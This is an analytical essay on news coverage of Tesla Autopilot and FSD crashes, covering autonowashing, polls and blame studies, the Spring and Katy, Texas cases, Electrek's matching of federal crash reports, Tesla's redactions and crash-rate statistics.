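*Autonowashing* (2020), a paper by the researcher Liza Dixon, proposes its title as a word for marketing that makes a system seem more autonomous than it is. Dixon modeled the term on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. O'Toole (2021) quotes her full definition in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The definition covers "misleading claims which misrepresent the appropriate level of human supervision" that a product needs.

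Dixon's term covers more than names, and the best experiment on the subject, reported in the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), also tested more than a name. Researchers recruited 90 drivers who had never driven a Level 2 car. Half learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from training that emphasized its abilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from training that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both groups then drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a highway.

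Neither version of the training contained anything false, and both stated what the system couldn't detect. The AutonoDrive group was still more likely to believe that the car would react to a construction worker standing in the road. On the highway, its members kept their hands off the wheel for longer, and more of them took at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. In many cases the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

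This is good evidence that a slanted but accurate description can change how people drive. It doesn't show the effect of the name alone, because the researchers changed the name and the emphasis together. The IIHS telephone survey isolates the name's effect better but measured only opinions. The two studies make it likely that Tesla's wording raised expectations, as the California judge assumed in her ruling, but they don't support blaming the name for most of the misunderstanding.

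Dixon added that people can autonowash by accident, when they repeat a claim they don't know is false. That would include journalists and pollsters. After the fatal Williston crash of 2016, Rasmussen Reports' *Most Now Say Driverless Cars Make Roads Less Safe* opened with the death of "a passenger in a driverless Tesla car". Joshua Brown was the driver, and his car was Level 2. In the poll, 52% of American adults said driverless cars would make the roads less safe and 25% said safer, but the car that crashed wasn't driverless.

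### Why coverage might make people afraid

*Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) makes the best-known argument that heavy coverage of these crashes does harm. It draws on psychological findings that people judge a risk to be larger when examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic) and when the examples provoke strong feelings. Widely covered crashes are easy to recall and provoke strong feelings. People also lose faith in a computer program faster than in a human who makes a similar mistake (algorithm aversion). The researchers expected the resulting fear to put off buyers, push politicians into harsh rules and lead juries to overreact.

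The argument begins with a claim about the press. Shariff and colleagues wrote that every major news organization covered the Williston crash, and that none of the roughly 40,200 other people killed on US roads in 2016 got the same attention. Critics of the coverage like this comparison, but it is an assertion. Its authors didn't count any stories or cite anyone who had. It is probably close to the truth, although the actor Anton Yelchin, killed by his own Jeep six weeks after Brown, got enormous coverage as well. (He died in his driveway, so official road-death figures would leave him out.)

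The psychological research is better supported, but most of it covers other topics, such as predicting students' grades. Whether it applies to crash news depends on whether people notice the stories and then change their minds.

### Opinion before and after crashes

The clearest change in opinion came in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe on the 18th and a Tesla driver died in a crash in California on the 23rd. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares a poll of 2,201 adults from that January with one of 2,202 adults that ended on 1 April. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, well beyond each poll's two-point margin of error.

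Tesla's crash may have had little to do with it. Sixty percent of the adults in the second poll had heard at least something about the Uber crash, but only 40% had heard about Tesla's. Tesla did not confirm until 30 March, the poll's second day, that Autopilot had been on. One advocate of automated cars told Morning Consult that the public tends to lump the two kinds of vehicle together. If so, Uber's crash may have hurt Tesla's reputation more than Tesla's crash hurt Uber's.

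The drop looks smaller alongside earlier and later polls. Fortune (2017) reported a Morning Consult poll from the previous September, and Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe* quotes one from 2021.

| Morning Consult poll | Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers | Less safe |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 (voters only) | 22% | 35% |
| January 2018 | 33% | 36% |
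| 29 March to 1 April 2018 | 27% | 50% |
| 2021 | 22% | Nearly half |

The share of people who thought the cars safer was higher after the two deaths than it had been the previous September. Different samples may explain some of the increase, but opinion on an unfamiliar technology evidently changes even without a crash. Polls by AAA, the American motoring association, followed a similar path. In early 2017, 78% of Americans said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. That fell to 63% late that year and rose to 73% in April 2018. The crashes seem to have reversed most of the recent drop in fear, but people were no more afraid than a year earlier.

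Most people in one survey said the Tempe death hadn't changed their view of automated cars. *Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* analyzes the survey, in which 442 of 726 respondents reported no change, 263 said they had become more negative and 21 more positive. Among those who had become more negative, 59% wanted to limit automated cars to 25 mph, compared with 27% of those whose opinion hadn't changed. But people don't reliably report why they hold an opinion, and some who had always disliked automated cars may have cited the crash as a reason.

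The effect may also fade. *YouTube AV 50K* (2018), a collection of comments on videos about automated cars, shows that comments became sharply more negative in March 2018 and recovered within months, though YouTube commenters do not represent the general public. Fortune's *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported two surveys taken around the Williston crash, the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for Tesla alone. The surveys found that people had become more aware of self-driving cars and slightly less interested in riding in them.

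In 2021 Morning Consult told poll respondents, partway through the questionnaire, about Teslas that had crashed while using Autopilot and the investigation NHTSA had just opened into them. The share who trusted automated vehicles rose by one point, which is within the margin of error, and the share who didn't trust them stayed the same. According to the passages that Ohio State University quotes, news of the crashes and the investigation had largely not reached the general public.

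That result is a problem for both sides of the dispute over coverage, because if most people never noticed the stories, the coverage can't have frightened or warned them much. It doesn't prove that coverage is harmless. Reading a sentence or two in a questionnaire affects people much less than watching a week of television with video of the crash, and people who have just stated an opinion are reluctant to contradict themselves a few questions later. Nearly half of the public already thought the cars less safe, so many of those most likely to be alarmed may have been alarmed since 2018.

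The polls support a narrower version of Shariff and colleagues' argument. A shocking first crash of its kind, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, can shift opinion by more than ten points, at least for a while. There is little sign that regular stories about smaller Tesla crashes have a similar effect. Nobody seems to have polled the public before and after a minor crash like the one in Utah.

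### How safe people say the cars must be

The same three researchers later ran three studies, with 4,566 people in all, to measure how much safety people want (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, *How safe is safe enough?*, 2021). In the first, 1,745 Americans named the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride. Half were considering a self-driving car, and the other half a human Uber or Lyft driver whose safety record they could see. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

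People also rated their own driving very highly. The typical respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated themselves higher demanded more from the car, which makes sense, since riding with a worse driver is less safe than driving oneself.

The second study, with 896 people, used a ranking among American drivers instead of percentages of accidents. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, and the results were otherwise much the same as in the first study. The wording was confusing, because the question gave examples of cars that were 10% or 50% safer and then asked for a ranking.

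In May 2018, eleven days after the crash in Utah, Shariff and colleagues tested whether making people more modest about their driving would lower their demands on self-driving cars. They told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. These participants then ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, while the rest ranked themselves at the 73rd. Those who were told this also demanded less of human drivers, but they demanded almost as much of self-driving cars as the others did.

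On average, participants in that study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Only the 11-point difference is specific to machines. The standard for human drivers is already well above the 50th percentile, so people would make most of the "extreme" demand of any stranger who drove them. The answers were also hypothetical, and the researchers mention passengers who are nervous about an automated car but relax soon after getting in.

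None of the three studies showed participants a news story, so they can't show whether coverage raised the demands. But they suggest another way a company's promises might make its crashes worse for its reputation. Shariff and colleagues point to research on betrayal aversion, the particular anger people feel when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment, participants awarded larger punitive damages when a smoke alarm started a fire than when a refrigerator did. In another, people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, although the second was better overall.

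A company that sells its software as safer than a human driver has put itself in the position of the smoke alarm manufacturer. Shariff and colleagues thought that repeated promises of safety may have made the reaction to the 2018 deaths stronger, and they advised the industry to talk more about convenience. They didn't test this on cars. An experiment could test it fairly easily by describing the same crash to two groups and telling only one what the manufacturer had promised.

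### Whom people blame

People mostly blame the driver when a car like Tesla's crashes, whereas algorithm aversion alone would lead them to blame the machine first. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people in five studies to judge invented crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most cases, the car had a main driver and a backup who was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake, and either could be a human or a machine.

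When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the one that made it, and which one it was made little difference. The results changed when both failed to act. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), the earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants. The ratings combine blame with responsibility for causing the death, on a scale from 0 to 100.

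| Main driver | Supervising driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of supervising driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human (as with Autopilot) | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the machine less whenever it shared control of the car with a human. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might react too little to faulty automation, and that juries might not hold manufacturers liable. They thought the press had done something similar in 2016, when it focused on a rumor that Brown had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for the rumor. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who also worked on this paper, had warned three years earlier that the public would react too much. The warnings are compatible because the first was mainly about driverless cars and the second is about shared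 control, but most critics of Tesla coverage quote only the first.

The gap between human and machine also shrank as the studies became more realistic. It was 17 points in the first study, 11 in the fourth, which presented the crash as a newspaper article, and less than 3 in the fifth, which used the same kind of article with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Most demographic groups in the fifth study still blamed the human more, but the difference was too small to matter much.

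In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people, and then another 317, short stories about a crash caused by a driver's mistake. The driver was a human in some stories and a machine driving alone in others. Overall, participants blamed the machine more for the same mistake, although the difference was small and the second study was inconclusive for simple situations. High expectations don't seem to be the reason, since participants thought the machine more likely to make a mistake. Franklin and colleagues suspected that journalists share this tendency and would pass it on to their readers.

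Readers' verdicts on a Tesla crash probably depend on who or what they think was driving. Those who believe the car was driving itself will judge only the car, while those who know that a person was supposed to be supervising will consider that person's responsibility first. A headline about a "driverless" Tesla pushes readers to judge the car more harshly.

Once people know that a human was supervising the car, little will dissuade them from blaming that human for a crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) described a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time and then suddenly prompted its driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Each of 250 participants read one of five versions, in which the driver was attentive, reading the news, choosing a podcast, or daydreaming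 for a shorter or longer time.

Participants blamed a distracted driver more than an attentive one, even though they understood that the distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash. This was true whether the news or a wandering mind caused the distraction, and they shifted no blame to the car or its manufacturer. Research on supervision suggests this is unfair, since people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and the NTSB's findings on the Williston crash suggest the same.

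*Intelligence brings responsibility*, an experiment with an AI driving assistant, found that participants held the driver more responsible than the assistant after a crash, but considered the two equally responsible when the assistant was active and the trip ended safely.

People can blame the driver for a crash and still blame the company or want it to pay. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites an analysis of social media comments on automated-car crashes in which people blamed the driver, the driving system and the publicity for the vehicle. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. The jury in the *Benavides* case similarly blamed mainly the driver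 but still awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

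## Whether the system was driving: equipped, engaged, overridden or at fault

People judge a crash by who or what they think was driving, so a report that gets this wrong will mislead them even if the rest is accurate. "A Tesla on Autopilot crashed" could mean that the car had the system, that someone had switched it on, that it was controlling the car when it crashed, or that it caused the crash. On the first day, reporters can usually confirm only that the car had the system.

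### Four claims and the evidence for each

A car is equipped with driver assistance if the system is installed, whether or not anyone is using it. The model and year usually establish this within hours, but it explains very little about a Tesla crash because nearly every recent Tesla has some form of driver assistance. Even manufacturers can get it wrong at first, as Ford did with the pickup in the 2022 federal data. Ford attributed the mistake to having to report fatal crashes quickly, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2022).

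Engaged means someone had switched the system on. A driver may say so at the scene, but drivers can be confused, injured or afraid of prosecution. The car's own data are better evidence. A manufacturer that marks a crash "verified engaged" in its federal report has used such data to confirm that the system was on. But the reporting window opens 30 seconds before the crash, so the system may have been off by impact. A car traveling at 49 mph covers about four-tenths of a mile in that time.

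The data can also arrive very late. NHTSA's file on how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility lists a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, for which Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024.

Investigators need a record of the pedals, the steering and the software in the last seconds before a crash to find out whether the system was controlling the car. In March 2019 a Model 3 hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, about ten seconds after its driver switched Autopilot on. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot was engaged during ill-fated Model 3 crash in FL*, the NTSB found that neither the driver nor Autopilot tried to avoid the truck. At 68 mph, the car covered roughly 1,000 feet in those ten seconds, apparently with the software driving. The driver and the system can also share control. A driver who presses the accelerator takes over the car's speed, but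 the system may go on steering.

A system is at fault if the crash probably would not have happened without it, or with a better one. It can be in control without being at fault, for instance when it is holding the car at a red light and another driver hits it from behind. It can also contribute to a crash that happens under human control, by handing the car back too late. The driver and the system can both be at fault, as the NTSB's findings on the Williston crash show.

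| Claim | Evidence needed | When the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped | Model and year, or the manufacturer's records | The same day |
| Engaged | Data from the car; the driver's word is weaker | The driver's account within days, the data after days or many months |
| In control | A record of pedals, steering and software in the last seconds | Within days if the company publishes it, otherwise after months or never |
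| At fault | A full investigation or a trial | After a year or more, for the few crashes that get one |

### Spring, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Model S left a residential street in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Its 59-year-old owner and a 69-year-old passenger died. Jalopnik and the Bloomberg columnist defended the coverage of this crash.

Emergency crews found one man in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, and Shepardson and Jin of Reuters later credited that statement with "prompting widespread media coverage". Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash* reported a relative's account that the owner had climbed into the back seat at the start of the drive. Electrek also said local media had presented the crash as involving an autonomous vehicle, although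 Tesla sold no such car.

The police were right about where the bodies were but wrongly assumed that the men had been in the same seats when the car hit the tree. Reporters then reasonably inferred that if nobody was in the driver's seat, the car must have been driving itself, and that only Autopilot could have done it.

The first contrary evidence came after 23 days, in the preliminary report of 10 May 2021 (NTSB, 2021). It described footage from the owner's home security cameras, which showed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him. Investigators also tested a similar car on the street. They could switch on its cruise control but not Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and Autopilot needs both. The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage, so nobody could simply look up what the system had been doing. The NTSB warned against drawing conclusions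 about the cause, but its findings gave good reason to doubt the original story.

In October investigators recovered data from a damaged crash recorder. The NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied and that the car had reached 67 mph. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot vindicated by event data in highly publicized fatal crash* quotes more of the update: both seat belts were buckled, and the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%. The car had traveled only about 550 feet from the house. If it accelerated steadily to 67 mph, the trip took about 11 seconds, leaving the owner very little time to climb into the back.

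Electrek's word "vindicated" was slightly premature. A driver can press the accelerator while Autopilot is on, so the pedal data showed that a person was controlling the speed but not that Autopilot was off. The test on the street was better evidence that it was off.

The NTSB published its final report on the Texas crash in February 2023, almost 22 months after it happened. The street had no lane lines, so Autopilot could not have worked there. Cruise control would have gone no faster than about 30 mph and accelerated more gently than the car did. Shepardson and Jin reported that the NTSB's data review also found that Autopilot had not been used at any time while the man owned the car. *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023) reports that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash. His blood alcohol was 0.151 grams per deciliter, almost twice the Texas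 limit. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control, because of alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

The car was equipped with Autopilot, but the driver had not engaged it. CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash* reported the finding that the driver had been in his seat, but its full headline still repeats the earlier description, ending "with no one behind the wheel".

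### Katy, Texas

The Katy crash of 19 June 2026 is a harder case because the driver had engaged the system. He was alone in a Model 3 on a residential street that ends at a T-junction, where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman.

The first reports relied on the driver and the sheriff's office. *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed* (2026), an ABC News story carried by WDBO, quotes a statement in which the sheriff's office said the driver had been operating the car "with an automated driving assistance system". An editor's note reads "updated for clarity" without explaining what changed. The web address of ABC's own copy still contains the words "allegedly autopilot mode", so an earlier headline may have used them.

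The Associated Press opened its story with "a Tesla using an automated driving feature" slamming into a home. Further down, the story, which ABC News carried as *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), cites the driver as the source for the feature's use and adds that "it's not clear what role, if any, it played". PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, quotes the New York Times headline as "Tesla Driver Using Autopilot Crashes Into Home, Killing a Woman, Officials Say".

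Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied for the company on X on 22 June, three days after the crash. He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, had reached 73 mph and was still pressing the pedal after the impact. The AP added his reply to its story that evening. In the version The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, the reply begins in the fifth paragraph, and the opening sentence still describes "a Tesla using an automated driving feature".

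PJ Media reasonably objected that reporters trusted the driver too much. His word was the main basis for the headlines, and a driver who has just killed someone has a motive to blame the car. But Tesla also had a motive to blame the driver. The victim's family sued both the driver and Tesla two days after Elluswamy's post, and only the company had the data when he wrote it. PJ Media still wrote that Tesla had "confirmed" the driver was at fault. It also complained that the press had treated Tesla's guilt as settled, which isn't true of the AP story.

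Other evidence soon supported Tesla's account of the pedal. On 1 July the sheriff announced that the driver had been charged with manslaughter, as ABC13 Houston's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into home, killing woman* (2026) reported. Two days later, ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) cited court documents that described an override seconds before the crash.

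The NTSB published its preliminary report on 15 July, 26 days after the crash. According to the NTSB, the driver had FSD (Supervised) engaged at the time of the crash and had manually overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The report does not determine the probable cause. If the agency takes as long as it did for the Spring crash, it will publish its final report in about April 2028.

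The main open question is why the driver floored the accelerator. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he said he was making a food delivery, switched on FSD while changing the music and then "passed out". Police saw no signs of intoxication, and he never touched the brake. Investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

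The searches suggest that the driver found the system too slow and might have pressed the pedal to speed it up, but they don't show what he did that evening. If he did lose consciousness with his foot on the accelerator, he overrode the system without meaning to. The pedal data would look much the same in either case, and the word "manually" doesn't show whether he pressed the pedal deliberately, though a jury might see a great difference between the two.

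### How "overridden" became "disabled"

Several outlets overstated the NTSB's findings. Engadget wrote that "the acceleration disabled the FSD system" and attributed this to the NTSB, which had only described an override. Unlike a disabled system, which is off, a system whose speed control the driver has overridden may still be steering, and it can control the speed again when the driver releases the accelerator.

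In its headline for Condon's Associated Press story, Fortune wrote that the car "was actually being steered by a human". The NTSB's published summary doesn't mention who or what was steering. Condon was more careful in the story itself, describing the finding as "suggesting" that the software was not to blame.

The steering may not have mattered much by the end. At 70 mph, a right turn at a tight residential corner, with a radius of say 10 meters, would need about ten times the sideways grip of ordinary tires, so neither a person nor a computer could have made it. A more useful question is whether a car that can detect a house ahead should still accelerate when the driver fully presses the pedal, which is close to what the plaintiffs argued in *Benavides*. Tesla designed how the car responds to the pedal, even though the driver pressed it.

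The Next Web reported that the NTSB had found that "the driver, not FSD, caused" the crash, and that this "clears" the software. KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026), which was tagged as AI-assisted, described the override as "causing a fatal crash". The NTSB had not yet determined a cause, though KPRC's description may turn out to be correct. The headline of ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) was accurate and just as dramatic.

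In June, then, some reporters implied that the car was driving because the system was engaged, and in July others concluded that the driver was at fault because the system had been overridden. The July versions favored Tesla, so dislike of the company can't explain them. Reporters had to fit a technical finding into a few words, and "disabled" is easier to understand than "overrode".

Many of the reports also named the wrong product. The New York Times headline used "Autopilot" for a car running FSD (Supervised), and so did ABC7 Chicago in July. The distinction matters for a crash at a T-junction, because only FSD is supposed to make the turn.

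### Crashes reported without the system

Reporters can also miss driver assistance altogether, as they did in the nine fatal crashes that Electrek had matched to Tesla's federal reports by 15 October 2026. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more from an ongoing investigation of the federal records.

The federal reports don't name victims or streets, so Electrek has to work out which crash each one describes. It starts with the details Tesla leaves visible, including the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. It converts the reported time from UTC, the international standard time, to local time and compares it with the time police gave. Then it checks that no other fatal crash in that city and month fits.

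Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* matches a fatal crash in Moraine, Ohio, to one that Tesla reported. On 23 July 2025, at about 8:15 p.m. according to police, a three-wheeled motorcycle and another vehicle collided at an intersection, and the 55-year-old rider died. Tesla had reported a fatal crash between a Model X and a motorcycle in Moraine that month, at 00:09 UTC, which is 8:09 p.m. in Ohio. A random time of day would fall within six minutes of the police's time about once in 120 tries, and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month.

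The vehicle type did not match, because the local reports described a "sedan" and a Model X is an SUV. Electrek considers this an ordinary mistake in early reports, which is plausible. The other details fit well enough that the match is very probably right.

The match doesn't show why the rider died. Tesla recorded the car at 49 mph with driver assistance "verified engaged", and police left the cause under investigation. An Electrek reader who looked at a map suggested that the motorcycle might have pulled out of a side road, in which case neither a person nor the software may have had time to stop. Tesla's video of the crash might show whether that happened, but the public can't see it.

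Electrek found an even larger gap between the news and the federal report on a crash in Clute, Texas. On 20 May 2026 a 23-year-old school IT technician died when his Model 3 left the road, went through a park fence, hit an empty swimming pool complex and caught fire. Police thought he had probably suffered a medical episode. According to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*, no police statement or news report gave a speed. In the federal report, Tesla gave the speed as 104 mph on a street and listed driver assistance as "verified engaged".

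Electrek set out several explanations. The system might have contributed to the crash, but neither Autopilot nor FSD normally drives at 104 mph on a residential street, so the driver was probably pressing the accelerator. Tesla's speed figure might be wrong. Or the driver might have fallen ill and pressed the accelerator involuntarily while the system was on, in which case the police theory and Tesla's report would both be correct. The driver in Katy said something very similar had happened to him.

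### What the matches can't show

In the body of its Clute article, Electrek says that nobody knows whether driver assistance caused the crash, but its headlines are less careful. One of them, *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, is about a Model Y that turned left into the path of a pickup in Batavia, Illinois, killing a passenger in the Tesla. Tesla had confirmed only that some driver-assistance system was engaged. Electrek inferred that it was Full Self-Driving because the car was turning at an intersection, which Autopilot doesn't do. But the driver could have had Autopilot on while approaching the intersection and then turned manually, and Tesla would still have had to report the system as engaged.

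In two other cases, another vehicle rear-ended a Model 3 that had stopped in a live freeway lane, first near Lake Mary, Florida, and 25 days later in Mesa, Arizona. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* suggested that Tesla's data could explain the Florida stop. The two crashes are similar enough that a software fault is worth investigating. But Tesla designed Autopilot to slow down and stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings, so a car whose driver had fallen ill could stop in traffic with the system working as intended.

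Other outlets tend to drop such qualifications. Gizmodo repeated the two freeway matches and wrote that "Tesla's self-driving systems were engaged in both accidents", though the cars may have been using the simpler Autopilot. Electrek acknowledged that it couldn't tell which system had been on in another matched crash, in which a Model Y left an Alabama highway and hit two trees.

Electrek is also campaigning for Tesla to publish the hidden details, and each new match supports that demand. This is a reason to check its interpretations, but the matching relies on public records and news reports that anyone can compare. Electrek is not consistently hostile to Tesla. It agreed with Musk about the Utah crash in 2018, and in 2021 it used the Spring case to warn against "jumping to conclusions" about Autopilot.

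The matches can't show how often the press misses driver assistance, but they show that it happens in fatal crashes and that local reporters could hardly have avoided the omission. In Clute, the driver was dead, the police apparently didn't know the system was engaged, and Tesla had reported this to the federal government but hadn't announced it in Texas. In Katy, the driver survived and told officers about the system, so headlines mentioned it within days. Whether the press connects a crash with Autopilot may therefore depend partly on whether the driver survives to report it.

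### What Tesla hides and what it releases

Tesla removes three details from the public version of nearly every report: the description of what happened, the software version, and whether the car was on a road where the system is meant to work. NHTSA can see these details, but the public sees only a label marking them as confidential business information. Electrek counted 3,953 Tesla reports and found the description blacked out in all but two. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of theirs.

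Tesla's stated reason, according to Electrek, is that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public. The concern has some basis, since a rival could use the software versions and descriptions to work out which releases had which weaknesses, and plaintiffs' lawyers could use them to find clients. But the other manufacturers face the same risks and publish their descriptions anyway, although they have far fewer crashes to describe. When the Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, it also kept its reasoning confidential as commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

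Electrek accuses Tesla of releasing data only when it makes the company look good, but part of its evidence is weak. Of the two reports without a blacked-out description, one had no text. In the other, about a 2023 crash in Onamia, Minnesota, Tesla said it had filed the report by mistake and neither Autopilot nor FSD was involved. Electrek takes this as proof of selective disclosure, but a report filed by mistake contains no information about the system to protect.

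The Katy crash is better evidence for the accusation, because Tesla published the accelerator position and speed within three days, details of a kind it withholds elsewhere. The Clute crash complicates the accusation, though. The car was going 104 mph on a local street, so the pedal data might well point to the driver, as they did in Katy, yet Tesla had not released them. Perhaps Tesla speaks up only when it is publicly accused, and nobody had accused it over Clute until Electrek did. If so, its silence about a crash is not good evidence that the data are damaging.

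Tesla's selective release of crash data still distorts the news. When the company publishes data about a famous crash, reporters can explain that the driver overrode the system. Without the data, the crash stays unexplained or never becomes a Tesla story. Someone who judged the software from the crashes Tesla has explained would find mostly driver error, because the company chose which ones to explain. The data Elluswamy posted about the Katy crash appear to have been accurate, since they agree with what the NTSB published three weeks later, but that crash may not be typical.

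### Whether corrections reach the same readers

News organizations covered the later findings in both Texas cases. Reuters and the Associated Press reported the NTSB's conclusions about Spring, and the AP, Engadget and Houston television covered its report on Katy. Critics often say that corrections get less prominence than the original accusations. It is unclear how many of the people who saw the first stories also saw the later ones. Finding out would require counting the stories, excluding reprints, and their readers at both stages, and no such count seems to be available for either crash.

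How quickly findings are published probably makes a difference. The NTSB published its main finding about Katy within four weeks, when many readers would still have remembered the crash. After the Spring crash, readers waited six months to learn that somebody had been in the driver's seat and 22 months to learn the cause.

A new story also leaves the old one unchanged, and people may keep finding the old one through search engines. PJ Media quoted a post on X claiming that the New York Times reporter had refused to update or correct the Katy article. If so, the paper could defend that decision, because its headline accurately reported what officials had said, and the NTSB later confirmed that the driver had engaged a Tesla system. But a reader who finds only that article would not learn about the accelerator. A dated note at the top, linking to the NTSB's report, would fix this without requiring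 the paper to admit an error.

The local stories about Clute and Moraine also need such a note, but their editors may not know it, because nobody tells a newspaper when an entry in a federal spreadsheet turns out to describe a crash it covered months earlier.

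## What crash stories and crash statistics show about relative safety

Reading every Tesla crash story and correction would not show whether the cars are safer than others. That comparison requires crash rates, the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. A news archive includes only some of the crashes, which editors picked because they were unusual, and it doesn't include the distance driven.

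An invented example shows how weakly the number of stories depends on safety. Suppose that 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on a country's roads, and that one carmaker's assistance system halves that rate. Its customers drive 5 billion miles a year with the system on:

5,000 million miles × 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles = 30 deaths a year

Thirty deaths a year is one every 12 days, enough for a new story every fortnight about a system twice as safe as the average. If the system had no safety benefit, there would be 60 deaths a year, but a newspaper with room for one such story a fortnight would publish 26 in both cases. The mileage and the safety benefit in this example are made up, but the average death rate is realistic. NHTSA put the American rate at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department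 Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.10 for 2025.

Counts from the federal crash reports also lack mileage. Tesla's reports for July 2026 list 236 crashes with driver assistance engaged, four of them fatal, which was a record according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). At the 2025 national death rate, about 360 million miles of driving would be expected to produce four deaths. Tesla's running total for FSD was 6 billion miles in October 2025 and 6.4 billion by mid-November, according to *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman). So owners were probably already driving about 360 million miles a month with FSD in late 2025, not counting Autopilot. The July deaths are therefore compatible with a death rate at or below the national average, but nobody can calculate the rate without the assisted mileage for that month.

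People also mean different things when they ask whether Teslas are safer. Tesla compares its cars with assistance on and off. Someone choosing a car wants to know how Teslas compare with other makes. Robotaxis have no driver to assist, so the useful comparison is with human drivers in the same cities. A good result in one of these comparisons is weak evidence about the others.

### Tesla's claims for assisted driving

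Tesla has published crash figures since 2018 and has always claimed a large safety benefit from Autopilot. InsideEVs reported that Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2024 were one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot on, one per 1.29 million without it, and one per 670,000 for the average American car. A year later, Tesla said Autopilot users were nine times less likely to crash than unassisted drivers, down from ten times earlier in 2025. *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (Nedelea, 2025) reports that the crash rate had risen for the third quarter in a row.

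In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for FSD (Supervised), with a longer explanation of its method. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that owners in North America were driving around 5 million miles before a major collision and 1.5 million before a minor one. Tesla presented this as seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. A year later it claimed nine times fewer, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an issue of a newsletter critical of the company.

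Tesla's cars report their own crashes. Tesla generally counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, regardless of fault. It attributes the collision to FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before impact. To get the US average, Tesla divides the total miles driven by all American vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed.

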